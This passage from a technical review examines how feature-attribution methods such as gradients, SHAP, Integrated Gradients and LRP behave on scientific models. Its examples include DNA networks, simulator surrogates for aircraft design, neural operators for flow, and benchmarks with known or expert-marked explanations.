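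$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{a} = G_{a} - \tfrac14\,(G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T).$$

If the derivatives at a position are (3, 1, 1, 1), subtracting their average of 1.5 gives corrected values of (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). The estimated effect of a mutation from A to C is −2 both before and after the correction, because it is the difference between the two letters' derivatives. The score of A, the letter present, falls from 3 to 1.5.

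The gradient in this example points 60° away from the simplex, and at that angle the arbitrary component is 87% as long as the whole gradient. At 30° it is half as long. In convolutional networks trained on artificial sequences, about 5–15% of the positions in each heatmap had an angle above 60°, 10–20% above 45° and 20–40% above 30°. Majdandzic and colleagues had planted patterns in these sequences, so they could check the heatmaps against them. The correction consistently improved maps from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Expected Gradients. The researchers found similar angles in networks trained on laboratory measurements, where they judged the improvement mostly by eye against known binding patterns.

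The correction takes one line of code, but it removes only this source of noise. Its effect on individual maps can be small, since many large angles occur where the scores are low. Users can avoid the problem by changing each position in turn to each of the other three letters and running the network on every mutated sequence, since these are all still real DNA sequences. That takes 600 runs for a sequence of 200 letters, compared with one backward pass for the gradient.

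### What happens when part of the input is missing

Methods such as SHAP and LIME have to hide inputs, often by replacing them with black patches or average values. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give an example from brain scans. A network correctly labels a scan "tumour" but relabels it "healthy" after they black out irrelevant parts of the image, although the tumour is still visible. The errors tend to go in the same direction, so they do not average out. Researchers call this missingness bias and measure it by comparing how often the network predicts each class on intact and masked inputs.

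Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and add a small linear layer, $R(z) = Wz + b$, after its output scores $z$. They fit $W$ and $b$, only six numbers when there are two classes, so that the corrected output for a masked input matches the network's output for the intact input. In tests on medical images, medical questions and tables of patient data, this correction often worked as well as or better than retraining the network on masked inputs or changing its architecture. On two of the tables, tree models with built-in support for missing values had more bias than the same models with missing values replaced by averages. LIME and SHAP also selected better sets of pixels on the brain scans after the correction.

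The linear layer is fitted to give the answer for the intact scan whichever part the mask covers, so a scan with its tumour blacked out still counts as "tumour". But an attribution depends on the prediction falling when the tumour is hidden. The layer receives only the output scores, so it can correct a general lean towards "healthy" but cannot distinguish masks that hide the tumour from masks that don't. The explanation also describes the corrected model instead of the original.

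Their measure counts classes, so it does not apply directly to regression. The comparable symptom in the powder model would be a predicted strength that steadily rose or fell as the user blacked out more of the micrograph, whatever the hidden parts showed.

### Keeping altered inputs realistic

The simplest precaution is to change linked inputs together. Higgs and colleagues suggest perturbing "super-features", such as dynamically coupled fields or connected regions, and the turbulence studies similarly scored whole ejections. If the two identical columns are grouped, the group receives the full 4 under either kind of Shapley value. However, group scores do not show how the credit divides within the group, and hiding a whole region can leave an unphysical jump at its edge.

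Researchers can also drop correlated inputs before training. Higgs and colleagues describe a study of South Asian monsoon storms by Hunt and Turner, who removed inputs until no two had a correlation of 0.5 or more. This works for a short list of variables, such as the design parameters of an engineering surrogate, but it would remove most of a temperature map, where neighbouring cells are nearly alike. The remaining inputs also carry information about the dropped ones, so their scores partly reflect inputs the model never saw.

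Conditional sampling keeps every altered input plausible, but it requires a model of how the inputs vary together. Chen and colleagues assume a normal distribution and a linear model, and even then the computation for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They only have to do this computation once per dataset, after which each explanation is fast, and random sampling can shorten it. Higgs and colleagues warn that Earth science data rarely provide good support for the distributional assumptions such methods need.

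For images and fields, a generative model can fill a hidden patch with realistic content. Sridhar and colleagues note that such models are complex, that some need training for each network, and that they can add artefacts. If a physical field such as temperature is so smooth that the surrounding values nearly determine the patch, a good generative model will restore almost the original values, and the prediction will barely change. Every patch could then score close to zero, even if the network relies heavily on the field as a whole.

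Scientists can also make the change physically consistent. In other experiments with Pangu-Weather, Hakim and Masanam added a low-pressure disturbance with suitable winds, temperatures and humidity. They used regression on historical data to calculate how every other variable usually varies with the height at one point, then added the whole pattern to the average atmosphere, fading it to zero 2,000 kilometres from that point. The network developed realistic storms from this disturbance.

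Regression is much less work than building a generative model, but it captures average relationships and may fit an unusual storm poorly. It also respects conservation laws only as far as those averages do. Where scientists know the laws, a stricter version could impose them directly, for example by moving matter to another part of a cosmic map instead of deleting it. In either case, the model responds to the whole disturbance, so the experiment cannot show how much of the response came from the height field and how much from the wind.

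## What a surrogate for a simulator needs from an explanation

Engineers who train a surrogate model on design parameters can usually avoid linked inputs because they choose the parameters for every simulator run, so they can vary wing sweep and tail shape independently. Their difficulty is that they want to understand the simulated aircraft, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients describe the network that imitates the simulator.

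Using a surrogate for a simulator adds a link to the chain from explanation to model to phenomenon. The explanation approximates the surrogate, the surrogate approximates the simulator, and the simulator approximates the real aircraft. Palar and colleagues conclude that an explanation is meaningful only where the surrogate is accurate, and only as far as the simulator's data represent the real system.

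Suppose a simulator computes a temperature as $y = 10a + 10b$ degrees, where $a$ is a pump setting and $b$ a valve setting, both between 0 and 1. The two settings matter equally, but the engineer varies $b$ only between 0.48 and 0.52 because the existing plant runs there. Within that range, a surrogate that ignores $b$ and always adds 5 degrees is wrong by at most 0.2 degrees. Held-out runs from the same plan would not expose the fault, and a perfectly faithful attribution would give the valve a score of zero. If the engineer concludes that the valve is irrelevant and opens it fully, the surrogate's prediction will be 5 degrees too low.

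No explanation method can fix this, because the runs contain almost no information about $b$. The sampling plan has to cover the whole range the engineer wants to ask about. A common choice is Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into as many intervals as there are runs and places one run in each interval. The surrogate also has to be accurate across the whole range. Palar and colleagues warn that optimisation often ignores overall accuracy, so a surrogate that worked well for finding the best design may be a poor basis for explaining it.

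### Inputs that matter only in combination

Engineers often begin with a global question: which parameters have any influence across the design range? They can fix the others and spend their runs on those that matter. Sobol indices answer this by treating each parameter as random and dividing up the variance of the output. The first-order index of input $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

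where $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]$ is the average output when $X_i$ has a given value and everything else varies. The total index $S_i^T$ adds the variance from all the interactions that involve $X_i$.

Take $Y = X_1 + X_1 X_2$, with both inputs independent and uniform on $[-1, 1]$. Each input has mean 0 and variance ⅓. The product has variance 1/9, and it is uncorrelated with $X_1$, so $Y$ has variance ⅓ + 1/9 = 4/9. Averaging over $X_2$ leaves $X_1$, with variance ⅓. Averaging over $X_1$ leaves 0 whatever the value of $X_2$. Therefore

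$$S_1 = \frac{1/3}{4/9} = \frac34, \qquad S_2 = 0, \qquad S_{12} = \frac{1/9}{4/9} = \frac14,$$

$$S_1^T = S_1 + S_{12} = 1, \qquad S_2^T = S_2 + S_{12} = \frac14 .$$

An engineer who ranked the inputs by first-order index would discard $X_2$, because its effects on $Y$ cancel in the average. Yet moving $X_2$ from −1 to 1 raises $Y$ from 0 to 2 when $X_1 = 1$ and lowers it from 0 to −2 when $X_1 = -1$.

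A partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction as one input changes, has the same weakness and would be flat for $X_2$. Individual conditional expectation plots draw a separate curve for each design. Here those curves would be lines with different slopes between −1 and 1, which would reveal the interaction.

The total indices add up to 5/4 because each includes the full interaction. Shapley effects, which apply the Shapley formula to the variance, split the interaction evenly between the inputs and give ⅞ and ⅛. None of these numbers has a sign, so they show that $X_2$ matters but not in which direction.

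Sobol indices also assume independent inputs. This assumption suits design parameters, but not uncertain operating conditions such as wind speed and wave height, which rise together. For those, Palar and colleagues recommend Shapley effects or accumulated local effects. Accumulated local effects average the change in the prediction over small steps in an input, using only designs near each value.

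### Twelve design variables of an aircraft

A designer also needs to know whether a change adds or saves fuel, and how much. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, using DRAGON, a concept for a 150-seat hybrid-electric airliner. A simulator computes the fuel for a mission from ten continuous and two categorical parameters, and takes two to five minutes per design. The team ran it on 1,000 designs, trained a surrogate on 300 of them and tested the surrogate on the other 700, where the error was 1.42%.

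SHAP scores for this surrogate are in units of fuel mass, and the team plotted them against each parameter's value. A higher fan pressure ratio tended to increase fuel, and a longer, narrower wing tended to reduce it. Sweeping the wing back reduced fuel up to about 30° and increased it beyond that. A single signed score can't show this reversal, so the engineer needs the global curve as well as the local attribution. The two strongest parameters, pressure ratio and sweep, also interacted, and pressure ratio mattered more when the sweep was small. If the plan had covered only sweeps close to 30°, sweep could have looked as irrelevant as the valve.

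Three tail measurements and the take-off distance each accounted for less than 1% of the importance. Their curves still rose and fell, and Saves and colleagues think the surrogate itself probably produced these trends. A reader who saw one of these curves alone, on an axis scaled to fit it, could easily mistake it for a real effect.

The categorical parameters are the layout of the turbine engines, with two options, and the electric architecture, with 17 combinations of motors and generators. The architectures have no natural order, and a model's output has no derivative with respect to them. Many programs encode the architecture as 17 columns of zeros and ones, but an attribution method may then score each column separately and evaluate aircraft with two architectures or none, much like the impossible DNA letters. Saves and colleagues kept the architecture as a single input, which let them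 compare options. They found that architecture 10 generally used less fuel than architecture 1, while 8 and 9 used more.

The definition of Sobol indices above requires only a probability for each option of a categorical input. Palar and colleagues consider the indices inappropriate for such inputs, but their objection applies better to derivative-based methods. They also know of no method that properly handles parameters that exist only when another parameter has a certain value, such as the size of a battery that some designs lack.

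Explanations also need a stated uncertainty. One source is the limited number of simulator runs, and another is the random sampling that methods such as SHAP use to save computation. To estimate the effect of limited runs, Saves and colleagues drew 100 random subsamples of the 300 training designs, trained a new surrogate on each and recalculated the importances. Retraining was necessary because repeating SHAP on one surrogate would measure only the sampling noise.

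Their surrogate also estimates its own uncertainty, which was highest near the edges of the design range and for architectures 1, 8, 10, 15 and 17. The team suggests running more simulations of these five. They include 10 and 15, which the team had picked out as the best for saving fuel, and 1, the reference for the comparison, so the most useful recommendation from the explanation relies on architectures for which the surrogate's predictions are least certain.

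### Surrogates that rank the inputs differently

Models can predict equally well while relying on different inputs, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. An engineer who explains only one surrogate cannot tell whether an equally accurate one would give the same ranking of input importance.

Saves and colleagues examined this with a simulation of residential segregation, in which people on a grid move whenever too many of their neighbours are of another type. It has five parameters, including the density of people and their intolerance. Because the simulation is random, they ran each of 200 parameter settings five times, which brought the typical standard error of the average result to about 4%. They then trained 16 kinds of surrogate on 50 of the settings.

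In a random forest, density mattered most for how sparsely the groups ended up mixed, and intolerance mattered most for whether people stopped moving at all. In a nearest-neighbour model, which averages the results of similar settings, most parameters seemed important. Saves and colleagues attribute the difference to that model's focus on local effects, but a simpler explanation is that it fitted badly. For the sparsity measure, it had the highest error of all 16 surrogates (11.75, against 6.86 for the forest and 4.31 for the best). Results from a Gaussian process, also more accurate than the nearest-neighbour model, agreed with the forest's.

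This is therefore not a clean example of the Rashomon effect, but it supports comparing explanations only among surrogates that predict well. Saves and colleagues propose a score for how closely two surrogates' rankings match. A close match is only partly reassuring, because surrogates trained on the same runs have the same gaps. For example, sixteen surrogates of the pump and valve could all give the valve no importance.

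### Results that change over time

Many simulators compute a time history instead of a single number. If the surrogate takes its own output as input for the next step, an explanation of its hundredth step is less trustworthy than one of its first. Palar and colleagues note that engineers rarely apply explanation methods to time histories. The simplest approach is to reduce the history to one number, such as the average or the peak, and explain that. Another is to write the history as a sum of a few fixed shapes, each multiplied by a coefficient, and explain the coefficients.

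The same technique works for an output field, where a few coefficients can describe a whole pattern of stress or flow. Explaining each point separately ignores how neighbouring points vary together.

### Scores that do not depend on the grid

Ordinary Shapley values treat every grid cell as a player, so the score per cell shrinks as the grid gets finer. Suppose a model predicts the average of a field along a rod, and the field is 3 on the left half and 1 on the right, so the prediction is 2. With 8 cells, each left cell scores ⅜ and each right cell ⅛. With 16 cells, all the scores halve. Dividing each score by the cell's width, as a fraction of the rod's length, gives 3 on the left and 1 on the right for both grids.

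This division is enough for a simple average. For a general network, Stiller and colleagues derive their density of scores from a theory by Shapley and the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which the players are the infinitely many points of a region. Let $\bar u$ be the reference field, $h$ the difference between the actual field and the reference, and $\hat F_x$ the surrogate's prediction at point $x$. The score of a region $R$ is

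$$\phi(R) = \int_0^1 D\hat F_x(\bar u + t h)\,[\eta_R h]\; dt ,$$

where $\eta_R$ is a smooth mask that picks out the region. The term under the integral is the rate at which the prediction changes as $h$ increases inside $R$ alone. This is the formula for Integrated Gradients, with a region in place of a single input.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients disagreed about $\min(x_1, x_2)$, but they coincide here if the network is smooth. Shapley values switch points from their reference values to their actual values in random order, so halfway through, about half of the points in every neighbourhood have been switched. A smooth network then responds almost as if the whole field were halfway between the reference and the actual one, which lies on the straight line that Integrated Gradients follows.

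The formula needs many gradient computations for each explanation. *OperatorSHAP* instead trains a second neural operator, the explainer, to output the density in one pass. The training repeats these steps:

1. Draw an input field on its own grid, a point $x$ to explain, and a random set of grid cells.
2. Run the surrogate with the actual values in those cells and the reference values elsewhere, and record how much the prediction at $x$ differs from the reference prediction.
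3. Run the explainer on the complete field, with an extra channel that marks $x$. It returns a density.
4. Integrate the density over the chosen cells, after shifting it so that its total equals the full change in the prediction.
5. Adjust the explainer to reduce the squared gap between this integral and the recorded change.

The explainer's training uses no correct Shapley values. It draws mostly very small and very large sets of cells, weighted so that the best additive fit is the Shapley value.

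Stiller and colleagues compared the result with a reference estimate that used up to 300,000 runs of the surrogate. KernelSHAP and RegressionMSR, which estimate Shapley values by sampling sets of inputs, were limited to 1,024 or 2,048 runs per explanation. The table gives the median correlation with the reference estimate. Burgers' equation is a simple one-dimensional model of flow with shocks, and the cylinder data use irregular meshes.

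| Data | Points | KernelSHAP | RegressionMSR | Integrated Gradients | OperatorSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 64 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Burgers | 256 | 0.946 | 0.596 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Burgers | 1,024 | 0.050 | 0.240 | 0.958 | 0.900 |
| Shallow water | 64 | 0.970 | 0.949 | 0.729 | 0.996 |
| Shallow water | 256 | 0.927 | 0.850 | 0.915 | 0.964 |
| Shallow water | 1,024 | 0.136 | 0.910 | 0.898 | 0.923 |
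| Flow past a cylinder | 64 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.946 |

For each equation, one trained OperatorSHAP explainer worked on all the grids. Its advantage over Integrated Gradients was clearest when the team replaced the predicted number with a yes-or-no decision. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so Integrated Gradients gave every region a score of zero, while OperatorSHAP's correlations stayed between 0.83 and 0.99. For ordinary predictions, Integrated Gradients did about as well on most equations and needs no training. Counting its training, OperatorSHAP takes less computation than the sampling methods only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations. An engineer studying one surrogate would rarely need that many, but a company that explains every prediction might.

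A test on advection, in which a field drifts downstream, shows how explaining a surrogate can differ from explaining the physics. The value at each point comes from one upstream location, so a correct explanation of the equation has a single spike there. The explainer's output had that spike, but it also had a larger one at the point being explained. Stiller and colleagues attribute the larger spike to connections in the surrogate that pass each point's initial value straight to the output. That spike is useful for checking the surrogate, but it is wrong as a description of advection.

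### A surrogate that splits its own output

Another option is to build the surrogate so that its prediction already comes in parts. Kumar, Bjorgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Courant*, describe a surrogate that summarises the input at a limited number of anchor points in space. To predict the field at a location $x$, it mixes the anchors' summaries, using weights that add up to 1. Because it applies no nonlinear step after the mixing, the prediction splits exactly into one field per anchor plus a constant offset:

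$$\hat u(x) = u_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \delta_k(x).$$

Each contribution $\delta_k$ is in the units of the predicted field, such as metres per second. The contributions concentrated in patches that together cover the domain, although the training does not require them to be local. In a simulated flow past a cylinder, they followed moving structures.

Proper orthogonal decomposition, a classical method, also represents a flow as a sum of shapes, but it uses the same shapes for all times and designs, so it captures moving patterns poorly. Courant's shapes adapt to the input, but the fifth shape for one duct need not correspond to the fifth shape for another, so an engineer cannot compare designs by comparing coefficients.

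The sum shows which anchor produced a part of the output, but not which input caused it, because each anchor's summary already combines information from across the input. An engineer would still need an attribution or a direct test to find out how a duct baffle's angle affects the flow at the outlet.

Courant's accuracy varied widely across tests. On a centrifugal pump, its normalised error was 0.17, against 0.29 for Transolver, a transformer-based surrogate. On a standard aerofoil test its error was 0.014, about seven times Transolver's 0.0019, and on a pipe-flow test it was about eleven times that of the best model. The models differ in many ways, so the simple decoder may not be the cause. But an exact explanation of a less accurate surrogate can be less informative about the simulator than an approximate explanation of a more accurate one.

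### When a lower error hides worse physics

A low average error does not guarantee that a surrogate has the physics right. In *Do Better Scores Mean Better Physics?*, Chakraborty and Chen (2026) tested four neural operators against laboratory measurements of flow around an aerofoil, made by tracking small particles carried by the fluid. Each model received 20 frames of measured velocity and forecast the next 20. The researchers calculated the errors in velocity and in fluctuation energy, which measures how strongly the velocity at each point varies around its average.

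| Model | Velocity error | Fluctuation-energy error |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | 0.083 | 0.541 |
| Convolutional neural operator | 0.102 | 0.657 |
| Hybrid Fourier–wavelet model | 0.121 | 0.534 |
| Transolver | 0.156 | 0.838 |

The convolutional model beat the hybrid on velocity but did clearly worse on fluctuations. An engineer who chose it for its velocity score and then asked what drives the fluctuations would get an explanation of something the model predicts badly. Measuring accuracy on the quantity being explained is safer.

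Chakraborty and Chen also shrank the fluctuations in the hybrid model's forecasts by 2.5% in one direction and 6.5% in the other. Both errors fell slightly, but the forecasts' share of the measured fluctuation energy, which was only about 81.5% before, fell to 75.6%. The squared energy error rose by about 4% in the most energetic tenth of the flow and fell by about 13% elsewhere. The researchers chose the amounts of shrinking using the same data, so this shows how scores can mislead and does not provide an improved model. All the results come from one aerofoil and 23 recorded flows.

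In another experiment, they removed the fluctuations from either the most energetic tenth of the input or a random tenth. All four models' forecasts changed more when the energetic tenth was altered. But removing fluctuations from energetic regions also changes the input more, so we would expect a larger response from almost any model that uses its input. The researchers also could not tell whether the models responded correctly, because nobody had measured what the real flow would do after such a change.

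### Running the simulator again

A surrogate is trained on a simulator's output, so an engineer can run the simulator on a changed input to find out what the surrogate should predict. For photographs, a person can judge whether an edited picture still shows a fox, but no program computes the score the picture should receive.

The surrogate is still needed, because an exact Shapley explanation of one DRAGON design, with 12 inputs and a single reference design, would take $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ simulator runs, or between six days and two weeks on one machine. Checking a particular claim is much faster. To test whether architecture 10 saves fuel compared with architecture 1, the engineer runs both with the other 11 parameters unchanged, which takes four to ten minutes. One pair of runs is not enough if the inputs interact. In the example $Y = X_1 + X_1 X_2$, changing $X_2$ has no effect when $X_1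 = 0$. The engineer should therefore repeat the comparison at several designs, including some where the surrogate predicts a different sign for the effect.

If a simulation is random, each comparison also needs repeated runs. In 16 of the 200 settings of the segregation model, people stopped moving in some of the five runs but not in others, so a single pair of runs could easily suggest an effect that is only due to chance.

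Changes to a field need more care because the simulator has to start from a physically possible state. Replacing a patch of the flow with its average can create a jump at the patch's edge, and the simulator's first steps may mostly smooth out that jump. Some simulators can also calculate their own derivatives, which can be compared with the surrogate's sensitivities at every point.

If new simulator runs contradict the surrogate, engineers can use them to train a better surrogate. Even if the runs match the surrogate's predictions, they confirm the effect only in the simulator, which may still be wrong about the aircraft. DRAGON's simulator uses fast, approximate equations, and Saves and colleagues suspect that it underestimates the effect of the engine layout. They recommend repeating the engine layout comparison with a more detailed simulator.

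## Benchmarks where the right explanation is known

Rerunning a simulator can check a surrogate's prediction, but not whether a heatmap divides that prediction correctly among the inputs. Scientists often judge the heatmap by whether it makes physical sense. A climate scientist whose network predicts rainfall from sea temperatures will probably accept a map that highlights the tropical Pacific, because El Niño affects rainfall in much of the world. The network may have relied on the Indian Ocean instead, and a map highlighting that region could look just as sensible. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies on breast X-rays, found that five checked their explanations only for plausibility.

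A benchmark replaces this judgement with a comparison. Researchers choose a function in which each input's contribution is known, generate data from it and train a network on the data. They then compare each explanation method's heatmap with the known contributions.

### Two benchmarks from geoscience

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea-surface temperature anomalies, which are departures from the seasonal norm. Each map had 458 grid cells, and the correlations between cells matched those in real observations. The output was a sum with one term per cell:

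$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}).$$

Each $C_i$ is piecewise linear with $C_i(0) = 0$, and neighbouring cells have similar functions. A sum of functions that each depend on only one cell is called additively separable. If the reference input is a map with no anomalies, the contribution of cell $i$ is exactly $C_i(x_i)$. A fully connected network, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, was trained on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000 it explained 99% of the variance in the output, compared with 65% for a linear regression.

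Convolutional networks look for local patterns, so Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) designed a second test for them in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. They generated images of circles and squares and trained a network to decide which shape covered more area. The network was right more than 99% of the time. Relative to a blank image, every pixel in a circle counts towards the answer "circles" and every pixel in a square counts against it. The task is classification, but the contributions are both positive and negative, as they usually are in regression.

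The table gives the correlation between each method's heatmap and the known contributions. The first column is an average over the 100,000 test maps, except for the positive-only rule, whose figure comes from one map. The second column gives the range for a few example images. The researchers found the same order of methods over many images.

| Method | Sea temperatures | Circles and squares |
|---|---|---|
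| Gradient, SmoothGrad | about 0 | not comparable |
| Input×Gradient, basic LRP rule | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Occlusion of single cells | about 0.8 | not tested |
| Deep SHAP | not tested | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.58, ignoring signs | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP, composite rule | not tested | 0.8–0.9 |

The 0.8 in the first column reflects what the network learned more than flaws in the explanation methods. For a sum of separate terms, Integrated Gradients gives exactly $C_i(x_i)$, and so does setting one cell to zero and measuring the change. Both would have scored almost 1 if the network had learned $F$ perfectly. Neighbouring cells warm and cool together, so a network can attribute some of one cell's contribution to its neighbour and still predict well. The linear regression, explained with Input×Gradient, scored only 0.55.

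### Why some methods scored badly

The gradient scored near zero because it measures how sensitive the output is to each input, not how much each input contributes to the output. If a cell is 2 °C colder than normal and its function has a slope of −0.5, the cell adds 1 to the output, but its gradient is −0.5. A reader who takes the gradient for a contribution therefore gets the sign wrong. In one example, the gradient was negative in the eastern tropical Pacific, where the true contributions were positive.

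We should expect an average near zero even from a perfect gradient. If every $C_i$ were a straight line, reversing the sign of all the anomalies would reverse all the contributions and leave the gradient unchanged, so a correlation of 0.3 would become −0.3. The artificial maps are equally likely to occur with their signs reversed, so the correlations would cancel on average. The result is therefore a reason not to read sensitivities as contributions, but it isn't evidence that the gradient measures sensitivity poorly.

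The LRP rule that passes back only positive contributions has a more serious fault, because it can give a positive score to an input that lowers the prediction. Take a network with two inputs $x$ and $y$, both equal to 1, and two neurons $A = 3x + 4y$ and $B = 5x$, with output $A - B = 2$. Input $x$ lowers the output by 2 and $y$ raises it by 4. The rule ignores $B$, because $B$ lowers the output, and divides the 2 between the inputs of $A$ in the ratio 3 to 4, so $x$ gets a score of +0.86. The same error occurred in the sea-temperature maps, where the rule marked the whole Atlantic as raising a prediction that it actually lowered.

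The rule also gives every score the same sign as the prediction, so if the network predicts below-average rainfall, every region appears to have lowered the prediction. This hides the balance between opposing influences, which a forecast often depends on.

A third problem in the circles and squares benchmark was gradient shattering. In deep networks, the gradient can vary almost randomly from one pixel to the next, which makes the maps from gradient-based methods noisy. The composite rule reduces this noise by applying the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers, and it preserves the signs by applying the basic rule in the fully connected ones. In a network nearly twice as deep, which counted atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) in simulated weather, the gradient-based maps were too noisy to interpret.

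### When the known answer depends on its definition

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, defined the right explanation by changing the input and recording how the trained network responded, so the explanation describes the network even if it learned the wrong function. They tested nine methods on classifiers of bird silhouettes, time series and three-column tables.

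For the tables, a value's true importance was defined as the change in the output when that value was lowered by a hundredth of its range. The plain gradient scored 0.98 out of 1 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.64. The change over such a small step nearly reproduces the derivative, so the gradient was almost certain to score well. Integrated Gradients scored higher than the plain gradient in the sea-temperature benchmark because true importance there was a contribution relative to zero.

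Miró-Nicolau and colleagues removed one part of the silhouettes at a time, such as the wings or the beak. Their training images included birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings was not off-manifold. The highest similarity any method reached to the true importances was 0.38. LIME had the lowest similarity, 0.29, but did best on a measure of whether high scores fall on relevant regions, because it gave the background little weight. For the time series, the best method reached a similarity of 0.52. They conclude that none of the nine methods was consistently faithful.

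### Whether the artificial tests are too easy

Mamalakis and colleagues admit that an additive function may not represent more complex physical problems. This simplification is hard to avoid because the contributions are only uncontroversial when inputs do not interact. In the earlier example, where load is pressure times area, Integrated Gradients splits the total of 6 evenly between the two inputs, while setting either input to zero removes all of it, and neither answer is the true one. On an additive function, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all agree when they use the same reference, so the benchmark can't test how they differ in handling interactions.

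*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) similarly found in simulations that different methods' scores varied most when the data had quadratic effects or inputs with a nonzero average. In simple cases, the scores were often proportional to each other and differed mainly in average and scale.

Benchmark networks also learn from far more data than most scientists have. The circles-and-squares network was trained on 450,000 images and was almost perfect, whereas the atmospheric-river network was trained on 2,370 and was 62% accurate. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) add in *Finding the right XAI method* that a known function only approximates what the network computes, because the network may produce the same output in a different way.

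These objections weaken the evidence from a good score much more than from a bad one. If a method gets the sign of a contribution wrong on a simple sum, researchers have no reason to trust it on a real weather model. But a method that scores 0.8 on the sum may still fail when temperature and humidity interact. Benchmarks can include interactions if researchers state how they define the right answer. Higgs and colleagues derive reference explanations for the Lorenz-63 system from its equations.

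### Heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

Another option is to have experts mark real images. Most people can't tell whether a heatmap lies on the right spot in a chest X-ray, as they could with a photograph. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Three other radiologists outlined the same images, which gave a human score to compare the saliency methods with.

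Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods. Its hit rate (how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the reference outline) was on average 29.4% below the radiologists'. The overlap between its highlighted region and the outline was about a quarter lower than theirs. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared several times in one image.

The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show why these numbers are difficult to interpret. Given one image with a device and one without, the network would score the first higher about 97% of the time, yet the peak of the heatmap fell on the device in only 36% of cases. The network had learned from labels for whole images, so it may have recognised these patients by something other than the device, in which case a heatmap that peaked elsewhere would be correct. Saporta and colleagues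 acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the network or the heatmap method was at fault. For this reason, Mamalakis and colleagues had declined to treat experts' outlines of atmospheric rivers as the right answer.

Later studies found no better agreement. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports hit rates of 57.5% for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, which processes the image as a grid of patches, on 520 findings. The radiologists' rate was 88.8%. The convolutional network, however, reached 96.4% for enlarged hearts at one hospital.

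Even that score may not mean much, since the heart is in nearly the same place in every chest X-ray. A map that always marked that place would find most enlarged hearts without using the image. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) compared heatmaps with guesses based on position alone, and the heatmaps did better for only a minority of findings.

### Why settings for photographs failed on grain

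In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2025) studied images of barley kernels. One network detected pink fusarium, a fungal disease, and another detected skinned kernels, which have lost part of their husk. Both networks were about 96% accurate.

Many explanation methods have settings that their developers chose on ordinary photographs, and the researchers found that the published settings did not work on images as different as these. LIME, for example, gives each segment of an image one score, so the result depends on how a program divides the image. Colour and outline often separate a cat from a sofa in a photograph, but a barley kernel is a single object on a blank background, and the disease may appear only as a pinkish tint over all of it. The team tried many segmentation programs and settings before finding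 one that consistently divided a kernel into several parts.

The team also had to choose how to merge the red, green and blue scores into one map. Taking the largest absolute value removes the sign, so evidence against a disease looks the same as evidence for it. Lenka Tětková told DTU Compute, a department of the Technical University of Denmark, that ten explanation methods applied to grain today would give ten different results.

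The right answer was also hard to define, because specialists often judge the kernel as a whole, and for a skinned kernel it is unclear whether to mark the bare patch or its edge. One annotator marked only the images where the answer seemed obvious. To test whether the networks used the marked areas, the researchers replaced them pixel by pixel with the image's average colour. Skinned kernels scored 0.50 and pink fusarium 0.18, where a higher score means a larger fall in the prediction. The fusarium network apparently relied mostly on other parts of the kernel, so a faithful heatmap would differ from the annotator's markings.

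The team ranked 13 methods, and an average of them, on 12 scores. They then averaged the reciprocals of each method's ranks, so first place counts as 1, second as ½ and tenth as 0.1. This favours methods that occasionally come first, since a first and a tenth place average 0.55, while two second places average 0.5. A version of LRP came first for both defects and the plain gradient came last. Another version of LRP came second to last for skinned kernels, so the rule used mattered more than whether the method was LRP.

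The winning version passes back only positive contributions in the convolutional layers and spreads the scores evenly in the first layer. That may suit explaining why a kernel is diseased, but the study does not support using it to explain a predicted number. Tětková and colleagues recommend repeating the whole evaluation for any other data or network.

### Scores that need no known answer

Most scientists have neither a known function nor expert outlines, so they rely on scores calculated from the network itself. Bommer and colleagues compared such scores on a climate task. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network to identify which decade between 1920 and 2080 a simulated temperature map came from.

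One group of scores measures faithfulness by deletion. The test replaces the 1% of input cells that the explanation scores highest, then 2%, and so on up to 50%, and records how often the network still predicts the same decade. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change early. However, the altered maps are unlike the data the network was trained on. Retraining the network on them, as in the remove-and-retrain test, avoids this problem but takes far more computation.

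Deletion needs further care in regression, where a prediction can rise or fall. If two cells contribute +3 and −3, deleting both leaves the prediction unchanged, although both affected it. Deleting the cells with positive and negative contributions separately avoids this.

The replacement value also matters. In a linear network with standardised inputs, setting some cells to their average changes the prediction by exactly the sum of their Input×Gradient scores. The test therefore tends to favour attributions over sensitivities, much as the benchmark with small steps favoured the gradient.

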